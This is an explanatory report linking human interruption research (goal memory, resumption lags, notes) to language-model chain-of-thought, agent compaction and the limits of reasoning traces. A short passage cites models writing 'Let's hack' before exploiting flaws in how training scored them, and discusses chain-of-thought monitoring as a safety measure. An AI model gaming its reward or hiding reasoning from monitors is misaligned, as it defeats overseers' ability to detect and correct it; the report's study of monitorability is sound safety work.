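# Can Written Notes Carry the Mental State Behind a Decision? Interruption Research and Chain-of-Thought

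## Interruptions, notes and model reasoning: the terms and the argument

Interruption research studies what happens when people leave a task and return to it later. Psychologists and software-engineering researchers have used it to learn how long people need to resume and what preparation helps. A similar question now arises for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these models write out a line of reasoning, called chain-of-thought, before they answer, and a model on a long job often has to continue from a summary of its own earlier work. People hope that a person's notes and a model's written reasoning can stand in for the thinking behind them, but experiments are needed to find out how far either can.

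### A programmer and her notes

Suppose a programmer is tracing a bug in an online shop. A customer sent back one item out of three, and the shop refunded too much. She has worked backwards from the wrong sum, through the function that prints it, to the one that adds up the order. She has ruled out the currency conversion, because she has seen the same error in an order with only one currency. She mainly suspects that the code applies a discount twice. She also feels that something is wrong with the cache, the store of recently used values, but she couldn't say why. She is less sure about the discount than she was five minutes ago, and if nobody interrupts her, she will open the cache code next.

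A colleague tells a programmer that the client call starts in a minute. Before leaving, she types "Refund too high on partial returns. Not currency. Discount applied twice? Check what calls it. Use order 4471." Forty minutes later she returns, reads the note and the code, and starts checking what calls the discount function.

The case is imaginary, but its details are common in real debugging. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, studied twelve professional developers working on 17 debugging tasks. The developers kept in mind what they didn't yet know and some guesses about what might be going on. None of them stated a formal hypothesis. One developer had four guesses about a single bug, read through the code from the top without first checking any of them, and eventually blamed a small piece of syntax. On average, the developers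 spent 57% of their time building this mental picture, so an interruption at a random moment is more likely than not to interrupt this work. Ko, DeLine and Venolia watched 17 developers at Microsoft for *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* and listed intuition as one source of such guesses, alongside colleagues, logs and the debugger.

In this report, the *state behind a decision* means anything inside a reasoner that would change the next decision if it were altered while the notes and surroundings stayed the same. For the programmer, this includes the discount idea, the verdict on the currency code, her waning confidence and the feeling about the cache, but not a tune in her head. The definition is broader than what psychologists call the *problem state*, which is the partial results a person holds in mind during a task. It doesn't require her to be aware of any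 of it.

*Notes* are any written trace a reasoner leaves for later use. For *Theory of Developer Momentum*, Starr, Mann and Storey (2026) interviewed 12 professional developers, nearly all of whom take notes to help them resume work after breaks, meetings and nights. One said that it "feels like prompting myself for tomorrow" (a prompt is the text a user gives a language model to work from). Another leaves the code broken on purpose, with a failing test and to-do comments to mark the place. The failing test is also a note, because the developer left it there to find again. The rest of the code, the bug report and the open windows are part of the surroundings.

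Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, describe an interruption as a timeline. It begins with a warning, here the colleague at the door. The *interruption lag* is the short time between the warning and the start of the interruption, which the programmer spends typing. Then comes the interruption, the client call. The *resumption lag* is the measurable time from the end of the interruption to the first action on the original task. During this lag, the programmer may simply remember what she was doing. In psychological models, every item in memory has an *activation*, which is how readily it can be retrieved, and the discount idea may still be active enough after forty minutes. Or she may rely on *reconstruction*, working out again what she was doing from the notes, the surroundings and her general knowledge of how such code goes wrong. An onlooker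 would have trouble telling whether she was remembering or reconstructing.

### How a language model writes, and how an agent works

A language model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and makes one pass of computation through a stack of layers, which yields a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and the model makes another pass. A reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand passes. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its *hidden state*. (Engineers also call these numbers activations. They have nothing to do with the activation of a memory.)

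The software stores some of the hidden results for the earlier text, called keys and values, in a *KV cache* so that the model does not have to redo all the work on that text for every new token. The model uses these results when it computes the next token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) point out in *State over Tokens* that this cache carries no information beyond what the model would recompute from the tokens.

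*Chain-of-thought* is text that a model writes before its answer and reads back as it continues. Asked how many chairs are in 17 rows of 24, a model might write that 17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68, and then answer 408. The text shows the intermediate numbers, which later passes can use, but not how the network got from "17 times 4" to "68". Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish models that reason this way because a user's prompt encourages it from *reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length before they answer or act.

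An *agent* is a language model inside a program that lets it use tools. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The program runs it and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. This sometimes continues for hundreds of steps. The *transcript* is all the text the model has received and written so far, in order, including its chain-of-thought.

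Agents get interrupted too. *ResearchGym* (2026) evaluates agents on real AI research problems in runs of 12 to 24 hours, during which machines crash, networks fail and budgets run out. For one agent, the researchers saved the full transcript after every turn. When a run broke off, they reloaded the transcript and the agent continued "as if no interruption occurred". A plain restart would have lost the agent's understanding of the code, its experimental findings and its plan.

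Reloading the whole transcript works only while it fits into the *context window*, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, gave their main coding agent a window of 176,128 tokens, but a long session can still fill it. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the software replaces the transcript with something shorter, most often a summary that the model writes. The agent is then in roughly the same position as the programmer after her call, with a page of notes and the files it had been working on.

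### Three tests for a set of notes

Suppose the programmer, working from her notes, finds a place where the code does apply the discount twice and fixes it, and the refund on order 4471 comes out right. Her notes have passed the *continuation test*, because the reasoner can finish the task from them.

Notes pass the *same-decision test* if the reasoner, working from them, makes the same decision it would have made without the interruption. These notes failed, because without the call she would have opened the cache code.

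Notes pass the *explanation test* if a reader can learn from them what produced the decision. A colleague reading the page can see that she had cleared the currency code, but not why, and will find nothing about the cache.

If she had written only "cache next", she would have continued in the same direction, but the colleague would not have known why. A long paragraph on why she suspected the discount might have fully satisfied the colleague. But if it had left out the order number, they might both have been unable to reproduce the fault, and the work would have stalled.

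The same-decision test measures whether an interruption changed the decision, not whether the change was for the better, so failing it isn't always bad. If the cache wasn't causing the problem, forgetting about it saved the programmer an hour. Several of the developers Starr and colleagues interviewed deliberately take breaks from hard problems because a night's sleep sometimes brings a better idea.

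The test is also hard to run on a person, since nobody can replay the programmer's afternoon without the call. Researchers can compare groups of people with and without an interruption, but that is less direct. An agent's session can be replayed. Woolford and Suzuki froze a coding session just before a compaction and ran it forward many times, both with compaction and without. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, two runs can differ even when nothing intervenes, so one compares how often each decision turns up. They did this because earlier evaluations had mostly measured what information survives a compaction or whether the agent can still complete the task, whereas many users complained that the agent went about the work differently even though it still had its plan and files.

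Chain-of-thought researchers have their own terms for what the explanation test covers. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which stated reasoning describes what actually produced the answer. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a reader of the chain-of-thought can predict or detect the behaviour of interest, which is a weaker requirement. Korbak and colleagues give "Let's hack" as an example of what models have written when about to misbehave, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how their training scored them. A reader who sees that line can flag the model's next action while knowing very little else about how the model arrived at it.

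### From interruptions to chain-of-thought

An argument connects the programmer with the model. It has three premises.

1. A person who returns to an interrupted task has lost part of the state that was guiding her, even with her notes and the work in front of her.
2. Some of that state she could not have written down, because she had no access to it.
3. A model's written reasoning stands to its computation as notes stand to a person's thought.

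Therefore a chain-of-thought is not a complete record of the model's reasoning.

The premise about loss starts from a common complaint. One developer told Starr and colleagues that before deciding on any next step, they had to build a mental picture of the system, which is "not preserved overnight", and that interruptions "pull down the castle". In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber write that a returning programmer has to recover plans, intentions and goals, as well as how far the plan had got and how the parts of the program work. They also cite a finding that written notes help people recall a task, but are worse than mental notes for recalling its contextual details.

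DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on notes. In a laboratory study, they compared notes alone with two kinds of automatic record of the programmer's recent activity. Programmers with either record completed interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those with only notes. By the standard of the continuation test, then, the notes lacked something useful. The premise is broader than this test, because a person can finish a task even when some of the mental state that was guiding her is missing.

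Notes also omit things for ordinary reasons. The programmer had one minute, and her reason for clearing the currency code may have seemed too obvious to type. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining mental models*, found that developers kept much of what they knew about their code only in memory, and that teammates interrupted them to get it. Developers could have written down what they were able to tell a colleague who asked.

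The premise about access concerns what a programmer could not report, however good the question. Parnin and Rugaber describe some possible examples in *Programmer Information Needs after Memory Failure*. One of their five kinds of programmer memory, associative memory, consists of non-conscious links between things that occurred together. They also discuss priming, in which a recent encounter with something makes a particular response to it more likely, and suggest that an interruption may weaken it. The programmer's feeling about the cache could have come from something like this. Perhaps a price two files back looked out of date and she never consciously noticed. In that case, she could have typed "cache?" in a note but could not have explained what made her think of it.

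Researchers have compared model reasoning to notes for some years. In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues let a model stop reading at any point to write down its thoughts. Others call the reasoning text a scratchpad. The third premise extends this comparison to what the text omits. The programmer's notes contain some results of her thinking but little of the thinking itself, and a chain-of-thought would likewise contain some results of the model's passes but not their hidden state. Levy and colleagues agree that the text omits most of the computation, but they object to the word "scratchpad" because a person's scratchpad supplements an internal memory, while a model's text is all that it carries from one pass to the next.

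One can accept that reasoning traces are incomplete without relying on psychology. Korbak and colleagues call them "incomplete representations" based on experiments with models, and they compare a trace to the numbers at a single layer of the network, which also don't contain the whole process behind a prediction. The argument from interruptions would add a reason to expect omissions. If its premises hold, a reasoner that writes will leave things out even when it is honest and has unlimited space. An incomplete record may still be worth reading, and Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers keep monitoring chain-of-thought as one safety measure among several.

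## Suspended goals and the time it takes to resume

Before her client call, the programmer meant to open the cache code next. Psychologists call an intention like this a *goal*, and the premise about loss depends partly on what happens to goals while people attend to something else. In *Memory for goals*, Altmann and Trafton (2002) modeled a goal as an ordinary memory, which fades, competes with other memories and needs a reminder to bring it back. Other researchers have since tested the model by interrupting people during puzzles and small computer tasks.

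### Goals without a stack

Many earlier theories held that people keep goals in a separate store called a stack, which works like a stack of plates. A new goal goes on top and comes off once the person has achieved it, leaving the goal underneath available exactly as it was. With such a store, the programmer would return to "open the cache code" as soon as the call ended, however long it had lasted.

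Altmann and Trafton think the goal stack began as a convenience. Early researchers wanted to explain the order in which people take the steps of a problem, so they assumed each goal would be available when needed and put off the question of memory. Later psychologists cited the assumption as if it were a finding, but it fits the evidence poorly. With a perfect stack, people would always take up the newest goal first and never forget one. In fact, when a task lets them take up goals in any order, they don't consistently start with the newest. They also tend to forget goals that remain after the main job is done, such as collecting the original from a photocopier once they have the copies.

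Their own model runs on ACT-R, a general computer model of human thinking, with its goal stack switched off. Goals are then stored in the same memory as everything else. Each has a level of activation, and a memory search returns whichever item is most active at that instant, so the most active goal directs behaviour. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the wrong goal sometimes directs behaviour.

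This rule has three consequences, which Altmann and Trafton call constraints. First, old goals interfere with the current one. A finished or abandoned goal fades gradually, and it competes until it has faded. The *interference level* is the average activation of the strongest competing goal.

Second, a new goal needs strengthening before it can rise above that level. A person strengthens it by repeatedly bringing it to mind, which takes time. If she strengthens it too much, it will compete more strongly with whatever she needs to think about later.

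Third, a person needs a cue to resume a suspended goal. Newer goals have become more active in memory, and without a cue the old goal can exceed them only through a chance fluctuation in activation. A cue is anything linked to the goal in memory, whether an object on the screen or another thought. Attending to it raises the goal's activation, which Altmann and Trafton call priming. The link has to exist already, so the person must have had the cue and the goal in mind together before the interruption. A written note can also be a cue if the person sees it again after the interruption.

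### A goal fading during a call

Without any help from cues, the activation of a goal is

m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, T is the number of seconds since she formed it, and ln is the natural logarithm. An item with an activation below zero is out of reach until a cue raises it.

Suppose the programmer spends a second and a half committing "open the cache code" to memory. The model allows one retrieval every tenth of a second, so n is 15 and T is 1.5, and the activation is ln(15 / 1.22), or about 2.5. When the call begins, she stops thinking about the cache, so n stays at 15 while T grows. Thirty seconds into the call, T is 31.5 and the activation has dropped to 0.98. It fades more slowly after that, reaching 0.65 after another thirty seconds.

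After thirty seconds, the cache goal's activation is still well above zero, but a newer goal may be more active. Suppose that seven seconds ago, during the call, she decided to look up an invoice and then strengthened that goal in the same way. Its activation is ln(15 / √7), or 1.73. If she now asks herself what she was doing, she will usually think of the invoice. A cue would have to add about 0.75 to the cache goal's activation to match that of the invoice goal.

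Trafton and colleagues note that this equation, a simplified form of the one in ACT-R, describes behaviour reasonably well for up to a few tens of seconds, so its result for forty minutes would not be reliable.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks of different sizes on three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, she must clear away the smaller ones, so she suspends the goal "disk 4 to peg C" while she works on "disk 3 to peg B", then returns to it. She has to suspend and resume goals in this way several times per game.

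Altmann and Trafton used timing data that Anderson and colleagues had collected from people solving four-disk and five-disk problems. In the simulation, each disk serves as the cue for its own goal. When a move uncovers a disk, the program attends to that disk and tries to retrieve its intended destination. The simulated times accounted for 99% of the variation in people's move times on four-disk problems and 95% on five-disk problems. When Altmann and Trafton disabled the retrieval of goals, so that the program had to plan again from scratch, the five-disk figure fell to 52%.

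They then left every setting as it was and used the simulation to predict errors, which they had not used to fit it. The simulation averaged 17.7 moves on the four-disk problems and 50.6 on the five-disk problems, where perfect play takes 15 and 31. People took 19.2 and 53.5. The errors matter because a rival simulation with a goal stack fits the move times equally well but, unlike people, never makes a wrong move.

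The timing data also gave a rough check on strengthening. A new goal arose about every seven seconds. If people strengthen every goal by the same amount, the interference level is

ln n − ½ ln t − s ln(1/(2s) − 1)

where t is the time between goals and s is the size of the random fluctuations, 0.3 in the simulation. With a second and a half of strengthening, the level is 1.86 and a new goal peaks at 2.51. With three seconds, the peak rises to 2.85 but the level rises to 2.55, and the margin shrinks from 0.65 to 0.30. Too little strengthening is no good either, since the goal then fades before it has done its job. Altmann and Trafton put the best amount at one to two seconds. People spent about 2.4 seconds per goal on the moves that required planning, which leaves room for that much strengthening and for working out the next goal.

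The evidence is weakest on the cues. The simulation shows that disks could serve as reminders, but Altmann and Trafton had no direct evidence that the players used them that way. Getting that evidence required interfering with the cues and observing the effect.

### Preparing to be interrupted

If people must link a goal to its cues before they suspend it, the interruption lag is when they can do it. Trafton and colleagues had 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory play a complicated planning game about equipping tanks for missions. They interrupted the game thirty times, each time with about half a minute of classifying aircraft on a simulated radar screen. Eight of the players got a warning eight seconds before each interruption, and the other nine got no warning. The controls froze during those eight seconds. All the players talked aloud throughout.

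The warned players prepared aloud before an average of 13.5 of their thirty interruptions. The others did so an average of 3.1 times, while already busy with the aircraft. Most of the preparation (62%) concerned what to do next rather than what had just happened. One player resolved to "adjust the munitions to get below the payload level when I come back". Most of the preparation (79%) also referred to something visible on the screen, as one would expect if people were attaching goals to cues.

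In the first twenty-minute session, the warning cut the resumption lag by about four seconds, less than the eight-second wait it required. By the second session the difference between the groups was no longer reliable, because the players who got no warning had learned to resume faster even without a quiet interval. With eight or nine people in each group, though, a modest advantage from the warning could easily have gone unnoticed.

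Hodgetts and Jones (2006), in *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, tested the cues themselves. They used the Tower of London, a puzzle like the Tower of Hanoi, but with disks of equal size and different colours that the player moves to match a target arrangement on the screen. Students at Cardiff University planned a six-move solution and began to carry it out. On some problems, a short mood checklist covered the screen after the third move. Hodgetts and Jones measured how long the students took to make the fourth move.

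Without an interruption, the fourth move took 3.5 seconds. When the checklist appeared at once, it took 6.65 seconds. When the screen froze for two seconds first, it took 4.81. A competing model by Anderson and Douglass, which also lets goals fade, holds that people rarely bother to prepare and would rather pay the price of forgetting later. It gives no reason to expect the pause to help. (As in the tank game, it saved no time overall, since two seconds of waiting bought about two seconds at resumption.)

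In the next experiments, the students sometimes returned to find that the disks had changed colour. The target had changed to match, so the correct move was still between the same two pegs. Even so, the fourth move took 5.69 seconds instead of 4.83. To test whether any surprise would slow the students down, Hodgetts and Jones also recoloured the pegs. This made no difference, whereas recolouring the disks again added about a second. A final experiment combined recoloured disks with a three-second pause before some of the interruptions. The pause helped only if the disks kept their colours.

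That last result is good evidence for the priming constraint because it ties the benefit of preparing to the survival of particular cues, but it isn't quite conclusive. Hodgetts and Jones point out that students may have needed longer to check a recoloured puzzle against its target. New colours might also have slowed a student who had forgotten the move and was working it out again from the display. For the programmer, the constraint means that the open file on her screen will remind her of the cache only if she had connected the two before she left.

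### Longer and harder interruptions

Because activation drops steeply at first and then levels off, the length of an interruption should matter most when it is short. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, had students programme a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and they had to follow a darting aeroplane symbol with the mouse until the recorder came back. In the first experiment, their first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in uninterrupted trials.

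The second experiment used interruptions of six lengths, from 3 to 58 seconds. The resumption lag in milliseconds closely followed the curve 1032 + 189.4 ln(x), where x is the length of the interruption in seconds. On this curve, the lag is 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58, so the first ten extra seconds lengthened the lag about as much as the next forty-five. The equation for activation predicts a curve of this kind, although other curves that flatten out would also fit six averages from eleven students.

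Most of the fading is over within 30 seconds, which may explain why an often-cited experiment by Gillie and Broadbent found that the length of an interruption didn't matter. Their interruptions lasted 30 seconds and 2.75 minutes, and they measured performance on the whole task rather than the first action. *Interruption of the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2006) used shorter interruptions and a finer measure, and did find an effect. The fourth move took 2.65 seconds without an interruption, about 4.9 seconds after a 6-second interruption and about 6.1 seconds after an 18-second one.

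The lag also depends on what people do during the interruption. In Monk and colleagues' third experiment, some students faced a blank screen, some followed the aeroplane, and some listened to a series of letters and judged whether each came before or after the previous one in the alphabet. Their average resumption lags were 1.32, 1.61 and 1.79 seconds. Each extra second of interruption added about 39 milliseconds to the lag in the letter task, but only 11 with a blank screen. Monk and colleagues attribute this to rehearsal, since people can keep the suspended goal in mind while facing a blank screen but not while judging letters.

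Hodgetts and Jones doubt that rehearsal is the main reason. They hid the target arrangement, so students had to work from memory, and fixed every interruption at nine seconds. The next move took 1.99 seconds with no interruption, 2.84 after an empty wait, 5.17 after easy sums and 6.80 after one hard sum. If the chance to rehearse mattered most, they argue, the empty wait should have added almost no time.

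They also had evidence against two other explanations. The number of competing goals can't account for the difference, because the easy condition involved four sums and the hard condition only one. The effort of switching away from a hard sum can't account for it either, because arithmetic placed between two finished puzzles didn't slow the start of the next one. They suggest that a demanding task uses up a limited supply of the activation that comes from context, leaving less for the suspended goal. The equation has no term for this effect, so it treats nine seconds of waiting and nine seconds of arithmetic alike, apart from any rehearsal.

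Other findings also fit the model awkwardly. People can be slower to return to a task they have only just left, although its goal has had the least time to fade. Altmann and Trafton admit that they can't explain this, and add that a stack doesn't explain it either. Monk and colleagues note that earlier studies had linked disruption to the similarity of the two tasks, among other factors, but the equation doesn't include similarity. Similarity could affect resumption through the cues, since a cue works best when it points to few other goals, and similar tasks are likely to share cues.

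It is also unclear whether goals fade with time at all or only get buried under newer ones. In most experiments, a longer interruption brings both more time and more competing thoughts. Monk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more frequent interruptions made people resume faster. If forgetting came only from the build-up of old goals, they should have resumed more slowly. But frequent switching may also have encouraged people to rehearse, and Monk and colleagues accept that interference contributes strongly to forgetting. The answer matters less for the premise about loss than for the theory, because either way a goal that was directing behaviour a minute ago no longer does so without help.

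### Slower, or different?

All these delays measure the time before a first action, which includes looking at the screen, moving the mouse, remembering or rebuilding the goal, and perhaps checking that it still makes sense. Hodgetts and Jones could show that students weren't starting from scratch, since planning a new six-move problem took 19 or 20 seconds and resuming an old one took far less. A longer lag is a sign that something had to be retrieved or rebuilt, but it doesn't show that the person had lost it for good, or that she then acted differently than she would have without the interruption.

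Monk and colleagues removed every wrong first click before they calculated the lags, so their curve describes people who resumed correctly. One has to look at the removed clicks to find out whether an interruption changes the next action.

In the experiment with six interruption lengths, a click counted as wrong if it departed from the student's usual order for programming the recorder. Students resumed with a wrong click after 2% of 3-second interruptions and 10% of 38- and 58-second interruptions. They could still see the recorder, with the cursor where they had left it and the selected button marked, which was usually enough for them to resume correctly. In the third experiment, the demanding letter task led to wrong clicks in 6% of resumptions, compared with 1% or 2% in the other two conditions.

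In the Tower of London experiments, by contrast, interruptions had no reliable effect on accuracy. In the study of interruption length, students needed extra moves on 15 of 80 problems after short interruptions, 13 of 80 after long ones and 23 of 160 with no interruption. This is weak evidence that interruptions don't affect decisions, because Hodgetts and Jones designed the task so that interruptions would affect speed rather than accuracy. They also counted errors over a whole problem, so the totals include mistakes made before the interruption or long after it, as well as any made right after it.

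*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) used a task that shows immediately when someone loses their place. Participants repeated a fixed cycle of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step asks for a simple choice about a few characters on the screen, such as whether one of them is underlined or in italics. Participants who lose their place answer the question for the wrong step, even if their answer to that question is correct.

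Interruptions that lasted 4.4 seconds on average tripled the rate of these sequence errors on the next trial. Interruptions of 2.8 seconds, about as long as a single step, doubled it. Other errors, such as giving the wrong answer to the right question, did not increase. The interruptions made people lose track of where they were in the sequence. If people had only been flustered or inattentive, both kinds of error should have increased.

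A person's place in the sequence is part of the state behind her decision, as defined here, because changing it changes what she does next. These errors therefore support the premise about loss more directly than any delay does. Comparing error rates doesn't show which steps an interruption changed, but a higher rate after interruptions means that some steps would have been different without them.

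The timing of an interruption may matter as much as its length. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005), in *Distraction and action slips in an everyday task*, reported that slips in a routine activity are more likely after a distraction toward the middle of a subtask. They attribute this to a person's changing sense of the context she is working in, rather than to a single stored goal that fades. On that view, the effect of an interruption depends on where in the work it falls, which the activation equation does not include.

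Unlike a fixed sequence, the programmer's choice between the discount and the cache has no known correct next step. For choices that depend on weighing information, *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found no evidence that an interruption changed how people gathered information, and no overall decline in how well they chose. Its explanation is that people remember some of what they learned before the interruption and combine it with what they learn afterwards. If so, they lose some of the earlier information but usually choose just as well. It is harder to tell whether they make the same choice they would have made without the interruption, because two groups can do equally well on average even if the interruption changed what some people chose.

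## Rebuilding a line of thought from notes and surroundings

When the programmer left for her call, she planned to open the cache code next. She also knew, from following order 4471 through two functions, that the total was right in the first and wrong in the second. Partial results like this make up her problem state, which is separate from her goal. Someone solving 3x − 12 = 0 has the goal of finding x, and halfway through, the problem state is 3x = 12.

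Altmann and Trafton's model stores goals and partial results together, but later versions of ACT-R keep them apart. The distinction matters for notes because a person can often recover a partial result without remembering it. If she forgets 3x = 12, she can add 12 to both sides again.

### Room for one partial result

Borst (2012), working with Niels Taatgen and Hedderik van Rijn, argues in *The Problem State Bottleneck* that people can hold only one problem state at a time. He gives the example of someone who goes to the living room for a book, takes a call about dinner on the way, and then cannot remember what she came for.

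According to his model, a person can use her current problem state instantly, and it doesn't fade. Storing a new one takes about 200 milliseconds and moves the old one into ordinary memory, where it fades as goals do. To get it back, she needs two mental steps of 50 milliseconds each, a memory search, and another 200 milliseconds to put the result back in place. The search takes

F e^(−A)

seconds, where A is the item's activation and F is a constant that Borst set at 0.3. If she stored the item once, t seconds ago, then A is ln(1/√t), leaving aside random fluctuations, and the search takes 0.3√t seconds. That comes to 0.6 seconds after a 4-second interruption and 1.04 seconds after a 12-second one. With the fixed 0.3 seconds on top, the interruption delays her by 0.9 seconds in the one case and 1.34 in the other.

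A writer has to rebuild her line of thought only if the interruption also requires her to hold partial results in mind. After a sip of coffee, she still remembers the reference she was about to cite, but during a phone call, the topic of the call replaces it. Interference depends less on how hard the two activities are than on whether they need the same mental resource. Taatgen's *When does doing two things at once work* gives the example of doing mental arithmetic while remembering a route. Neither task needs the eyes or the hands, but they slow each other down far more than steering and dialling do.

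To test the idea, Borst had 15 students alternate on one screen between entering a digit of a ten-column subtraction and a letter of a string. The easy subtractions involved no borrowing. The hard ones involved borrowing six times, so the students had to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column. In the easy typing task, the screen showed each letter as they needed it. In the hard one, they typed a ten-letter word that disappeared after they entered the first letter.

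When both tasks were hard, the students slowed down more than the difficulty of each task could explain, and their subtraction got worse in the same way. Two follow-up experiments made it unlikely that general mental load or a conflict over inner speech was the cause.

Brain scans give some support to the idea of two separate stores. Borst used the model to predict, moment by moment, how active each store would be while students did the two tasks in a scanner. The two predictions were very similar, but the one for the problem state best matched activity in the parietal cortex, toward the back of the brain, and the one for memory retrieval best matched activity in an area of the prefrontal cortex.

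### When the length of an interruption matters

If Borst is right, longer interruptions should be more disruptive only when both the task and the interruption need partial results. He tested this by interrupting the typing task for 4, 8 or 12 seconds with a stream of digits. In the easy version, students judged whether each digit matched the one before it, which they could do almost by eye. In the hard version, they compared each digit with the one two places back and had to keep updating what they remembered.

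As long as the typing was easy, an interruption of any length delayed the next response by about 400 milliseconds. The model hadn't predicted this delay, but it had predicted that longer interruptions wouldn't increase it. When the typing and the interruption were both hard, the delay was much longer and grew with the length of the interruption.

The model was wrong about easy interruptions to a hard typing task. It predicted a small, constant disruption, but Borst found a large one that grew with the length of the interruption. He suggested afterwards that typing a word from memory requires keeping track of both the word and one's position in it, and that only one of these can stay in the protected place. He then repeated the experiment with subtraction, where a student needs to remember only whether she has borrowed. There, the disruption grew with the length of the interruption only when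 both tasks were hard.

The second experiment is a fair test because Borst had stated the prediction in advance, but the statistical support is weak. The growth in the hard-hard condition only just reached significance (p = 0.0495), and the overall test for a combined effect of all three factors was not significant. The result also conflicts with that of Monk and colleagues, whose students resumed more slowly after longer interruptions even though their task, following an aeroplane with the mouse, doesn't seem to require any partial results. Both findings could be correct if goals fade during any interruption but partial results are lost only during some.

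Whether the programmer remembers her partial results depends on the kind of interruption. If she had gone to get coffee, she might have come back still knowing which function first had the wrong total. A client call would have given her other partial results to keep track of, and by Borst's account these would have displaced hers within moments, whatever she had typed before leaving.

### Working it out again

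A student who can't remember whether she borrowed can search her memory, or look at the previous column and do it again. Redoing the column is safer but usually takes longer. Borst had to prevent this in later experiments by hiding the columns students had already solved.

In *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption*, Salvucci (2010) argues that theories of resumption have dealt almost entirely with memory, although in many tasks people mostly recover the information they need by looking again. He built computer models of two such tasks to show that looking again can account for measures such as the resumption lag. On this view, a long lag may be mostly reading time and wouldn't show that the person had searched her memory.

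People can reliably reconstruct a thought only if what is in front of them determines it. In the subtraction task, the digits in a column determine whether one has to borrow, so anyone who redoes the column gets the same answer. The programmer can recover some of her problem state in the same way, by running order 4471 again and watching where the total goes wrong. But nothing on the screen determines her hunch about the cache, so she can't recover it that way. She might come to suspect the cache again, but only through a new line of thought that could have led somewhere else.

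People also combine the two routes. In *Spatial memory guides task resumption*, Ratwani and Trafton (2008) asked 13 students to work down a column of eleven numbers and copy out the odd ones. Partway through, addition problems covered the whole screen for 15 seconds. Afterwards the students took 4.5 seconds to enter their next number, compared with the usual 1.9 seconds between entries. An eye tracker showed that during this delay they most often looked about two rows above where they had stopped, rather than starting again from the top. More than half the time, they landed within two rows of where they had stopped.

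The last number students had copied was still on the screen, so they could have found their place by searching the column for it. To test whether they were remembering a location, Ratwani and Trafton gave another 36 students one of two interruptions. Half did sums, and the other half compared rotated letters and digits, which occupies spatial memory. Students who did the rotation task took longer to resume (4.5 seconds against 4.0), and their first look was off by an average of 3.5 rows instead of 2.6. The rotation problems weren't harder, since students completed more than twice as many of them and were just as accurate. So students remembered roughly where they had stopped, then used the numbers there to find the exact row.

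A returning programmer may do something similar with a file, but here too the method recovers only what is on the page. An eye tracker would show her going back to the right function, but not whether she still suspected it of causing a bug.

### A note with exactly the right content

Participants in most interruption experiments have no notes. In *Avoiding the problem state bottleneck by strategic use of the environment*, Borst, Buwalda and colleagues (2013) supplied a nearly perfect one. They repeated the subtraction and typing experiment with 24 students and, for half of it, put a small mark above the column, a "1" if a borrowing was in progress and a "|" if not. The mark was always correct, appeared next to the work, and gave the one fact a student needed.

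Having two hard tasks at once added 483 milliseconds to each subtraction response without the mark and 248 milliseconds with it. The students also seemed to make fewer errors with the mark, though overall accuracy was too high for a statistical test to confirm this. Borst and colleagues attribute the remaining delay to looking at the mark and reading it. If they are right, the mark completely replaced the lost item.

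When the typing was easy, the students apparently kept track of the borrowing in their heads instead of using the mark, although the mark was available and correct, and using it took less effort. This fits Gray and colleagues' *soft constraints hypothesis*, which holds that people choose whichever method is quickest at that moment, even if it leads to more mistakes. In four experiments, Gray and colleagues found that people relied on their own imperfect memory when they could have looked up perfect information a little more slowly.

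Under this hypothesis, what people memorise should depend on how long it would take to look up, so they memorise information hidden behind a few clicks but not information in plain view. Someone who keeps excellent notes within reach may therefore remember less when she is interrupted. When a screen holds many reminders, finding the right one takes longer, so she may rely on memory even though the answer is in front of her.

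### What programmers do before their first edit

Real notes are much less exact than a mark above a column, and real programs take longer to read. Parnin and Rugaber studied how programmers resume work by analysing about 10,000 recorded sessions from 85 of them. Twelve worked at one company and used the editor Visual Studio, and 73 were volunteers who used Eclipse. Parnin and Rugaber counted a new session after 15 minutes without activity in the editor, and measured the *edit lag*, the time from the start of the session to the first change in the code.

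The lag before the first edit was under a minute in only 10% of the sessions in which the programmer edited anything, and over half an hour in about 30%. The Visual Studio sessions also recorded where programmers went. In 209 of 1,213 sessions, they made their first edit in the same method (a small named unit of code) where they had last edited, and in 118 of those they looked at other places first. They typically visited between two and twelve places before changing anything. When they continued in the same method, they began editing within a minute 35% of the time.

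Forgetting probably doesn't explain all of these lags. Many of the sessions must have started with a new task, and the recordings don't show which, so Parnin and Rugaber call their figures upper bounds. People also need to read code to think about it, whether or not they have been interrupted.

The recordings provide little evidence about notes, because an editor can't record a sticky note on the desk, and Parnin and Rugaber didn't count comments in the code. They found that before their first edit, programmers looked at a list of tasks or bugs in 9% of sessions and at the history of the code in 4%. In a larger set of Eclipse data, people seldom used such lists for small steps. In October 2008, 10,311 programmers opened the task list in one popular tool, 101 used it to create a private task, and 11 used it to create a subtask, such as "Check what calls the discount function." Programmers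 do write such steps down, as Starr and colleagues' interviews show, but in places where researchers can't easily count them.

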